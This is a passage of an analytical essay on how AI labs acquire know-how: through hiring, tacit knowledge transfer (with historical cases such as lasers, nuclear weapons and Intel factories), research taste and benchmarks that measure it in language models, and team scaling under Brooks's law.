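This shows that a lab can get close to the leader without hiring from it. It doesn't prove that former OpenAI and Google staff had little to offer, because knowledge reached the Chinese labs by other routes, such as published designs and possibly distillation. Some of the Chinese labs' researchers have presumably also studied or worked in the United States. If imitation gets a lab within a few points of the frontier anyway, Meta paid its recruits for the last few points, or for a chance to lead later.

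### How much did the hiring matter?

The cases line up as follows. The gaps are in points on the Artificial Analysis index, measured in August or October 2026.

| Lab | Key people | Compute | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Owns Prometheus | 14 months since the overhaul | 2 points behind the leader |
| xAI | Founders from leading labs | Built Colossus | About 3 years | 7 points behind |
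| Anthropic | Founders from OpenAI | Rents several large sites | 5 years | In the lead |
| Moonshot | Few hires from American labs | Limited by export controls | About 3 years | 4 points behind |
| Thinking Machines | Founders from OpenAI | Small by comparison | About a year | One product, no frontier model by January 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founders from OpenAI and elsewhere | Small by comparison | About a year and a half | No model by January 2026 |

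Both the best and the worst performers in the table had experienced founders, so experience was clearly not enough. Compute separates the two groups better, since the labs with huge data centres all got within seven points. Moonshot is the exception, and distillation may help to explain why. However, the two start-ups without a model are also the youngest companies, and January 2026 is early to judge them.

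Meta changed almost everything at once between Llama 4 and Muse Wonder. It replaced its leaders, rewrote its software and opened a much larger data centre, Prometheus. It also had 18 months of other labs' published work to learn from. If Meta had kept its old team and given them Prometheus, they could have learned from Llama 4's mistakes and from every open model released in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated in June that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier, so the old team might well have closed most of the gap, though how much is unknown because Meta didn't try this.

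There is stronger evidence that the new hires sped up Meta's work than that they improved the final result. Meta threw out its old methods, had a working model nine months later and added 11 points to its score over the next four months. A company that has just lost its research chief doesn't usually move that fast. Still, nobody knows how quickly the previous team would have moved with Zuckerberg's full attention and the same budget.

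Failed attempts are also hard to count. Anthropic is well known as a spin-off because it succeeded, and Thinking Machines because its founders were already famous. Less prominent researchers who left a large lab, ran out of money and took jobs elsewhere would get little press coverage. If there were many such groups, the odds for a new spin-off are worse than these examples suggest. Large companies can also describe their failures as reorganisations, and the public learns about them mainly when someone like Musk admits them.

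### Does it matter which firms the hires come from?

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to follow people who moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. It counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms. For each year, it mapped how many AI workers each listed company lost to every other, separately for the United States, Europe and South-East Asia.

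They wanted to know whether it matters where a firm's recruits come from, apart from how many it has. To measure this they used PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Each firm passes its score on to the firms that hire its departing AI workers, in proportion to how many each one takes:

score of firm i = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × sum over all firms j of (score of j × share of j's leavers who go to i)

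N is the number of firms. Suppose a central firm has a score of 0.05 and loses 500 AI workers in a year, ten of them to your company. That adds 0.85 × 0.05 × 10/500, or 0.00085, to your company's score. Hiring ten of the 20 AI workers who left a minor firm with a score of 0.001 would add only half as much.

Li and colleagues then compared each firm with itself in other years. A rise of one standard deviation in the (logarithmic) score went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the following year. Enterprise value is roughly the cost of buying the whole company, including its debts. The link with earnings was weaker, at 1.3%, and could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The enterprise value estimate accounts for the number of AI and other employees, assets and cash, so a firm's network position carries some information beyond headcount. The amount is small, since the score on its own explains only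 0.4% of the variation in a firm's value over time.

The results for headcount are no more encouraging for a company that plans to raise its value just by hiring more AI staff. Firms with more AI staff were worth more when the regression included no other variables. Once it included network position, other employees and assets, firms with more AI staff were worth slightly less. These measures overlap a good deal, so the negative sign may mean little.

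The study also matched each firm whose rank suddenly jumped with a similar firm whose rank did not. In the following years, the firms that jumped were worth about 10% more than their matches, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 21%. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, which makes the result more convincing than a simple correlation. But the firms that jumped also went on to employ more AI workers, and those that report research spending increased it. As with Meta, this makes it hard to separate the effect of better-connected recruits from the effects of more staff and more money.

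Hiring of AI workers became more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms taking 73% of those who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But the firms at the centre of the hiring network changed often, which bears on whether latecomers have a chance. In the United States, about 27% of the central firms dropped out of that group each year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers.

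These results apply only loosely to frontier labs. The data cover listed companies, so they exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, and they end in 2022, before the hiring campaigns at Meta and xAI. The definition of AI work is broad enough to put Walmart and General Motors among the ten most central American firms. Market value is also a doubtful measure of technical success. Meta's shares rose 7% when it released Muse Spark (Rao, 2026, *Meta races to catch up to AI giants with new model*), although the model trailed its rivals on coding and analysts were asking whether the company had fallen too far behind.

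Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recruits may have carried no useful knowledge. A company with good prospects attracts both investors and ambitious researchers, so its value and network position could rise together without any transfer of knowledge. They suggest that telling the two explanations apart would require linking what recruits worked on at their old firm to the patents and products that followed at the new one.

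## Why is organisational know-how hard to transfer?

Companies that hire a rival's researchers hope to gain its know-how too, but hiring records don't show how much they gain. Scholars have studied the transfer of know-how more closely in other fields, where they could interview both the people who had a skill and the people trying to learn it.

### Building a laser from instructions

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build it reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed the North American groups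 they had learned from.

Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and had plenty of written material. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Two groups tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

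Know-how is hard to transfer partly because of secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so the visitors learned only what they thought to ask about.

But even the people who had built lasers often didn't know which features mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Meanwhile, a second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks sharing the discovery that rough electrodes were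 good enough could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Management researchers call it causal ambiguity when people succeed at something without knowing which of their actions are responsible. This differs from tacit skill, because anyone could have written down the transformer's properties if they had known to. AI developers seem to have the same problem. If a lab knew exactly why its best model was so efficient, its models would probably differ in efficiency by less than the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found.

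Collins chose this case to illustrate his argument and warns that it probably fits unusually well because the field was so new. By the time he wrote, a journal had published instructions that included scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory was following them, though it had telephoned the authors first and changed the electrode material as a result. So some of what nobody had written down in 1971 could be written down by 1974. In another case, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of a delay in repeating a physics measurement to missing tacit knowledge.

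### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons programmes had far more money and far better documents than the laser builders. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that these programmes still depended on tacit knowledge, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

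MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, reprints a study based on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The study reported that designers used detailed computer models but needed experience to judge when to trust them. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They estimated that the United States had between about 50 and 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

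Some of these witnesses were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case if only testing could keep designers' judgement sharp. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at what happened when countries tried to copy a bomb.

In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the original, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

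The Soviet Union spent part of the four years building an industry to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so the time taken reflects a lack of factories as well as a lack of skill. The documents may therefore have saved time, even though they appear to have saved none. Similarly, a company would take longer to copy GPT-3 if it first had to learn to make chips.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with an established industry behind it. Its cleared staff could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written, though tense relations made it harder to learn from people there. Livermore's first two tests failed, its third produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and it had no success until 1955. However, it had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying existing ones. Its failures therefore show that a team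 can have all the leader's documents and still struggle to advance the field, but they are weak evidence of how hard it is to catch up.

Countries that wanted only a working bomb did better. Every overseas programme's first test seems to have succeeded, so missing know-how delayed these countries but didn't stop them. MacKenzie accepts that the later programmes were helped by knowing that a bomb was possible and by skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. The developers who followed GPT-3 and o1 had similar advantages.

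### Transfers inside one company

Rivalry and secrecy complicate both histories. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, avoided much of this problem by studying transfers between units of the same company. He looked at 122 attempts to copy a practice that had worked well elsewhere in the firm, such as a set of procedures for developing software. The eight companies he studied included Chevron and Rank Xerox. Each practice needed many people working together, so no single person could carry it to the new unit. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party, and received 271 replies.

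The respondents rated nine possible barriers and how much trouble the transfer had caused. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which combines the barriers into one weighted sum and the difficulties into another, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and the weights show how much each barrier contributed.

| Barrier | Weight |
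|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the knowledge to use the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation is unsupportive | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient doesn't see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
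| Recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The barrier with the largest weight is what Szulanski calls a lack of absorptive capacity. Absorptive capacity is a unit's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful knowledge, and it depends mostly on what the unit already knows. This may explain why published designs helped some AI developers much more than others. DeepMind and Google already had people who could act on news of GPT-3, whereas a company with no experience of large training runs could read the GPT-3 paper and not know where to start.

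The negative weight in the last row is surprising because it means units that were good at keeping up new routines had more trouble. Szulanski suggests that they first had to unlearn their old routines. If so, an established lab like Meta's may find some methods harder to adopt than a start-up would. That would be a reason to rebuild from scratch, as Meta did.

In Szulanski's results, lack of knowledge hinders transfers much more than lack of motivation does, although managers usually blame failed transfers on jealousy or reluctance to accept outside ideas. The evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.87 suggests. The main analysis included only 87 replies because of missing answers, although a check with 142 gave the same three leading barriers. The same people reported the difficulties and rated their causes, and few would admit that they hadn't wanted to help. The sample also has few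 abandoned transfers, so the barriers that stop a transfer completely could be different.

### Why Intel could copy its factories

A company could adapt a practice to suit the people receiving it. Jensen and Szulanski, in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, expected this to make transfers across borders easier, but found that it made them harder. Difficult transfers could also lead to more adaptation, since a team whose transfer is going badly has more reason to change the practice.

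The chipmaker Intel avoids adaptation almost completely when it moves a manufacturing process to a new factory. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small change in one can ruin the result of another. Engineers often can't predict which changes are harmless. Under its "Copy Exactly!" method, Intel therefore copies everything that might affect the process, including equipment, settings and even piping, unless a change is physically unavoidable or brings an overwhelming benefit. Intel engineer Chris McDonald described the method in the *Intel Technology Journal* in 1998. Engineers compare measurements from the new factory with those from the original and look for the cause of any difference. By Intel's account, new factories matched the original's output of working chips much sooner with this method than without it.

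Copying everything avoids the problem of causal ambiguity, because nobody has to know whether the piping matters. But the copiers need enough information to tell whether the copy is exact. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, and the group gave up without finding out why. Intel's engineers would have had measurements from each stage of the original to compare with their own.

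Intel could do this because its process already worked and stayed stable while engineers copied it, and because those engineers had full access to the original factory. Intel also owned both sites, so it could buy the same equipment for each and forbid local improvements. A company trying to copy a rival AI lab doesn't have that access, or any authority over the rival's lab.

A lab that sets up a second team of its own has both. It can also copy its code, data and settings far more exactly than anyone can copy a factory. But its process isn't stable, because researchers keep changing the methods. An exact copy would give the lab a second team that could train its last model, which the lab already has. Intel used Copy Exactly! to spread a finished process from the factory that developed it, but still had to develop the next process in the ordinary way.

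Companies can try to make their changing routines easier to copy by writing them down. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo turned some of its internal procedures into 87 sets of instructions for AI coding agents and the engineers who use them. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that this saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, though Bakal, who reports the figure, designed the system. The paper also cites conflicting results for simpler instruction files. In one study, they cut the agents' running time by 28%, but in another, the agents completed fewer tasks and cost over 20% more to run. A company therefore can't assume that writing more down will help.

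### Which work can more people share?

Nathan Lambert's account for Interconnects of how labs organise training suggests that copying a team is likely to fail where people have to design things together. He thinks labs can easily add people to collect data, create tests and work on product decisions that don't depend on the model's design. He would add separate teams only where they don't have to design things together. For example, a team working on the model's character can work separately from one working on training algorithms. He thinks the core modelling team should stay small as the company grows, preferably in one room.

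The hard part is combining the results. Suppose ten teams each find a change that improves a small model. The changes may interfere with one another, for instance because two of them need the same share of the training text. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, and no lab can test them all at full size, so a few people have to decide which changes to include. These decisions are harder in pretraining because a lab does only a few large runs a year and a change that misses one has to wait for the next, whereas post-training can take in improvements almost continuously.

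Lambert lists several ways in which large organisations get these decisions wrong:

- Managers insist that every team or person contributes something to the final model, even if it makes the model worse.
- Directors hold up a release until it includes results from their own group.
- Leaders impose a technical choice that the experiments don't support.
- Everyone works towards a single test score, and the model stops improving at other things.

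A newcomer that copied a leading lab's organisation chart could still make the same mistakes, because the chart doesn't show whose evidence settles an argument.

Lambert thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google have cultures in which evidence from the training teams reaches senior leaders, though Google needed several reorganisations first. When he wrote, he thought Meta was still looking for one. But he infers which labs have this culture partly from how quickly they release good models, so their success can't also be evidence that the culture works.

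### What it took to make Tülu 3

Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models from the non-profit research institute Ai2, shows what a smaller team learned and how much of it others could use. More than twenty authors evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints in just over four months. Some were competitors' models or mid-run checkpoints, but hundreds were the results of separate training experiments.

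About 80% of the experiments used the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and took less than a day on 8 or 32 Nvidia H100 chips. Another 19% used the 70-billion-parameter model and took two or three days. Only a few used the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, which needed 256 chips for several days. The project used between 100 and 600 chips throughout, for a total of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.6 million and $3.7 million. Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The team trained many extra models in the last few weeks.

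Yet Lambert thinks two to four engineers could apply the finished recipe. That is only a fifth to a tenth of the original team, because they could skip most of the experiments. The hundreds of experiments probably helped by showing the team which changes mattered. If Lambert is right, most of what the team learned in those four months can be written down, which counts against the idea that know-how in AI is mainly tacit. But he presumably has in mind engineers who already know how to train models.

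The recipe's results carried over well from small Llama models to large ones, but Lambert says switching to a different base model is harder. A company with its own base model would therefore have to repeat some of the work. The team aimed at about ten tests, whereas frontier labs aim at hundreds. Lambert says best practice for balancing so many is far from established. He thinks compute limits projects like this most, followed by a shortage of people willing to keep grinding through experiments on data.

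### Does the know-how last long enough to matter?

Nuclear weapons design was stable enough for a designer to spend ten years learning the job. AI methods can change within a year, and researchers often move between labs, so a newcomer may not miss much by lacking a rival's experience. In the interview *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), podcast host Shawn Wang says that ideas spread between labs through "San Francisco parties" and people changing jobs. Californian employers generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor.

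The record of the past few years supports this objection. Anthropic has now overtaken OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. In the same interview, Wang's co-host, Alessio Fanelli, had cited Anthropic's inability to match GPT-4, even though its founders came from OpenAI, as a sign of how much know-how it takes to build such a model. DeepSeek also got close to the frontier with many early-career researchers. Neither lab could have advanced so quickly if training a frontier model took a decade of apprenticeship.

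But rapid change also makes copying less useful. If a method gives its users an advantage for twelve months, a follower that needs six months to learn it gets half the benefit, and one that needs a year gets none. Even a perfect theft would lose value this way. Fanelli noted that anyone who stole GPT-4 at that point would have had a two-year-old model. A follower can keep up only if it absorbs new methods quickly, and in Szulanski's study that ability depended on what a unit already knew.

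Some know-how also lasts longer than a year. In 2022 the OPT team rescued failing training runs by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and the K2 Team was still doing so in 2026. Since both teams published the technique, it no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. Habits such as sharing results quickly, or dropping a favourite idea when experiments don't support it, may last longer and be harder to copy, but nobody has measured this.

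Wang thinks skill in running very large clusters is the hardest know-how to transfer, because it may be specific to one lab's equipment. In 2026, however, Anthropic planned to take over a data centre that xAI had built, most of it within a month. This suggests its engineers expected to adapt quickly, although running a model for customers there would be easier than training a new one.

A lab that expects to lose people every few months can't rely on what they remember, so it has good reason to put as much of its know-how as possible into code, automatic checks and written procedures. That makes the lab less dependent on particular people and lets a second team inside the company start faster, but it also lets someone who gets into the lab's computers steal more of what it knows.

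## What is research taste, and can it be taught or measured?

Research taste is the skill of choosing what is worth trying. A thief who copied a lab's code, automatic checks and written procedures would learn how the lab runs experiments, but might still not know which one to run next.

### Why taste matters when compute is scarce

Suppose two teams each have enough compute for 100 experiments. One in 50 of the first team's experiments succeeds and one in 20 of the second's, so the first team gets two successes and the second gets five. To get five, the first team would have to run 250 experiments, which takes 2.5 times as much compute. Better taste can therefore act as a multiplier on compute, though these numbers are only illustrative.

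With unlimited compute, both teams could test every idea and the second team's advantage would disappear. In practice, labs are generating ideas faster than they can test them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an explosion of new ideas and projects among staff who work with its Claude models, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue.

Hiring more people doesn't necessarily make up for weaker taste. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A top researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a very good one gets insights from two. Hiring several very good researchers instead of one doesn't help much, because they all get the same two insights.

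Research taste usually means skill at choosing experiments, though some researchers also include interpreting the results. The essay *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes how well people choose experiments, how many they run, and how much they learn from each.

### How the AI Futures Project models taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives taste its own place in a forecast of how AI research might speed up. The group's earlier work, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, had already defined a "superhuman coder" by its speed at tasks such as implementing experiments, leaving out the choice of which to run. The newer forecast uses a simple product:

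research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on compute and coding labour, and extra compute has diminishing returns. Doubling taste is therefore worth more than doubling compute.

In the forecast, a median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7. The forecast assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile therefore has a taste of about 1.7, and one at the 99th about 2.7. On this scale, the 2.5-fold gap between the two teams is the same as the gap between a median researcher and one who just makes the top 1.5%.

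The evidence for these assumptions is thin. The forecasters cite a survey with 12 responses, which they say readers should treat with a lot of caution. The answers suggest that each step towards the top multiplies taste by about the same amount, which supports the shape of the distribution, but 12 responses are too few to establish how wide it is.

The forecast also averages taste across everyone doing research. One critic objected that the few best people probably matter more than an average implies, because they set the lab's direction. In a lab of 1,000 with the assumed spread, replacing the best researcher with an average one would lower mean taste by only about 0.25%. If that person decides what 200 colleagues work on, the real loss could be far larger. The objection fits Lambert's account of training teams, in which a small core group makes the final choices. One of the forecasters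 replied that they had planned to change the averaging but ran out of time, and that a more realistic version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls.

Taste and coding may be the same skill applied to larger and smaller tasks. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, doesn't separate them. As a result, it forecasts when AI could take over nearly all AI research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards.

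### Can language models recognise good research?

Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, tried to measure taste without relying on experts. They started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024 and narrowed them to 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these papers by how quickly each gathered citations over its first 15 months. A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and other models repeatedly chose the better of two ideas. These choices produced a second ranking, and the models' taste score was its correlation with the first.

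Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models were about equally bad at this. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini saw each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results, it scored 0.525. Mahajan and colleagues treated that score as a rough minimum for superhuman taste and concluded that the models fell short of it. They were reluctant to say that the models were worse than people, partly because they consider citation speed a flawed measure. A paper can attract citations because its authors are famous. Without scores from human researchers, it isn't clear whether the models had poor taste or citations are hard to predict.

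*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the judgment of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident in their scores and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

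Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. They gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and used another language model to check how well the proposals matched papers published in 2026. On ideas, the proposals matched the human papers 18% as well as those papers matched one another. The proposals often addressed the same problems but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap.

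However, agreeing with other researchers isn't the same as having good taste, especially for a lab that wants to move the frontier. In machine-learning systems, one of the four fields, Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched more than twice as many ideas as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came out 15 months later, yet the older model probably doesn't have better taste. Still, human experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the 2026 papers, with the largest gap on chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, so they probably weren't brilliant ideas that everyone had missed.

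### Choosing the next experiment

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into smaller decisions within a project. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers took an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to each of those points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, won 64%.

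Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human choice was weak. On 127 other moments, when the human choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If weak and strong human choices were equally common, Mythos Preview would win roughly 42% overall. The judge was also Anthropic's own model, so the improvement over time is more informative than the comparison with people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores results on data that the participants hadn't seen, instead of using raters. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The participant, a model or a human expert, describes experiments in words, and an AI coder, the same one for everyone, runs them and reports back for the participant to interpret. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. A participant that reaches the best expert's score in 20 hours, when the expert needed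 40, has a compute multiplier of 2.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The last column compares final results, measured as improvement over a deliberately weak solution.

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
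| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the compute, but its final results were only 14% better than theirs. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled only about every 15 months. The first trend is what matters to a lab that wants to go faster, but it gives little evidence that models can find what human experts can't. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions with the help of another AI model and found no component new to the literature. There were none in the human submissions either, so the tasks may not call for that kind of invention.

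The tasks also give quick and clear feedback, which frontier research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though that is too few tasks to be sure of the size of the drop. The benchmark also tests only how participants tackle a given problem. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than the best experts at this but did little better than guessing when Baig and colleagues had it judge proposals. Current models therefore seem better at planning experiments than at choosing problems, if researchers' preferences are a fair guide to which proposals are good.

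Forecasts are sensitive to this difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures forecast, the estimated chance that improving taste alone would keep accelerating AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the choice of problems improves as fast as the skills they measured. Three members of the AI Futures Project also helped design the benchmark, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent check on their forecast.

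### How do people acquire taste?

People presumably learn taste by making choices and seeing how they turn out, so they learn faster when results come quickly. Most of the Tülu 3 team's experiments took less than a day, so its engineers could correct a bad guess about training settings almost at once. Someone who works on year-long projects might choose only a handful of them in a career. Taste also goes out of date when methods change.

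Apprenticeship can shorten the process, because a junior researcher sees which ideas an experienced one rejects and can ask why. Baig and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that discussion helps. Before talking in pairs, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the judgements they felt strongly about. Part of the increase comes from leaving out less confident judgements, and some of the disagreements came from misread proposals, so the increase doesn't show that anyone's taste improved.

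Some habits of good researchers are easy to teach. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A supervisor could explain the humans' method in a minute, although learning to apply it under pressure to show progress may take longer.

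Knowing which experiments have failed may matter as much as training. According to Epoch AI, top researchers remember the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. If a team has 50 ideas, one of which works, and a new colleague knows that 30 of the others have failed elsewhere, the team's chance of picking the right idea rises from one in 50 to one in 20. That is the same improvement as in the first example, even though nobody's judgement has improved.

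### Taste, luck or better colleagues?

A researcher's record can also be good by chance. If 100 equally able researchers each ran 100 experiments with a one-in-50 chance of success, about five of them would get five or more successes by luck alone. Any given researcher would have only about a one-in-400 chance of doing so twice in a row, so a long record is much better evidence of taste than a single famous result. But a lab does only a few large training runs a year, so the people who direct them have short records.

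Pay is also a poor guide to research taste. Epoch AI estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but it points out that even a small difference in ability can justify a large difference in pay when the work reaches almost a billion users. Well-known researchers also tend to have more chips and better colleagues, both of which increase their number of successes.

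TasteVal removes some of these advantages by giving everyone the same chip, time and coder. The experts' results still varied a lot, which suggests people differ in taste. But with only a few attempts per task, luck could explain part of the variation. The evidence is stronger for models, because each one made six attempts at each task it was scored on, and the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

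A model's taste depends partly on how much compute it uses to think. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, so a lab can improve a model's taste somewhat by letting it think for longer.

### What can a rival copy?

Researchers who change jobs take with them their judgement and their memory of what failed. That memory may be useful immediately, within the limits of trade-secret law, but it becomes less valuable as methods change. They also lose access to the old lab's new results and to the colleagues who helped them rule out bad ideas, so they probably won't repeat all of the success that made them attractive to hire.

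Developers can also train taste into a model. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* describes a 2025 system that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. In a test of how well it generalised, the system was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards to train small models to make the same kind of prediction. A frontier lab could also train on its own logs, including experiments whose results were too poor to publish. A rival without those logs would have to repeat the failed experiments or train its model without that data.

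Once a model has the skill, anyone with access to the model can use it. An Opus 5.5 attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, has the same estimated multiplier as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A newcomer can therefore rent or download much of the skill needed to plan experiments on a well-defined problem. It still needs people with good judgement to choose the problems, and they are hard to identify from outside because their records are short and reflect their old lab's resources.

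## Does a lab with twice the researchers progress twice as fast?

Even if a lab finds people with good judgement and has the money to double its research staff, the second team may add much less than the first, whereas a car maker that builds a second factory like its first can make twice as many cars. Research differs because any number of people can use an idea at once, so finding the same idea twice is hardly better than finding it once (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

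How much a second team adds depends on how likely the first was to succeed. If each of two independent teams has an 80% chance of solving a problem within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, only 1.2 times as high. If each has a 5% chance, the two together have a 9.75% chance, almost twice as high. Duplicate teams therefore waste the least effort on problems that each team is unlikely to solve. A lab can also give the teams different problems, but then someone has to divide the work and combine the results.

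### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach newcomers the project. Some tasks also have to happen in order, however many people are available. Larger teams also need more communication, because a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of colleagues, which is 45 for 10 people and 190 for 20.

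Suppose every pair of researchers needs an hour a week to keep each other informed, and everyone works 40 hours. In a team of ten, each person spends nine hours on this and has 31 left, or 310 for the whole team. In a team of 20, each person has 21 hours left, or 420 for the whole team. Doubling the team raises its remaining working time by about 35%. A 21st member would add nothing to the total, and each one after that would reduce it.

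Organisations avoid most of these conversations by forming groups that rarely need to talk to each other. Splitting twenty people into two groups of ten, with a single contact between the groups, reduces the number of links from 190 to 91. Lambert thinks this works for collecting data or creating tests but not for the core modelling team. Newcomers also need less teaching after a while, so Brooks's law applies better to a rush to finish the next model than to a lab's growth over several years.

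### The parallelisation penalty

Economists usually combine these losses into one exponent, written λ (lambda):

speed of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ

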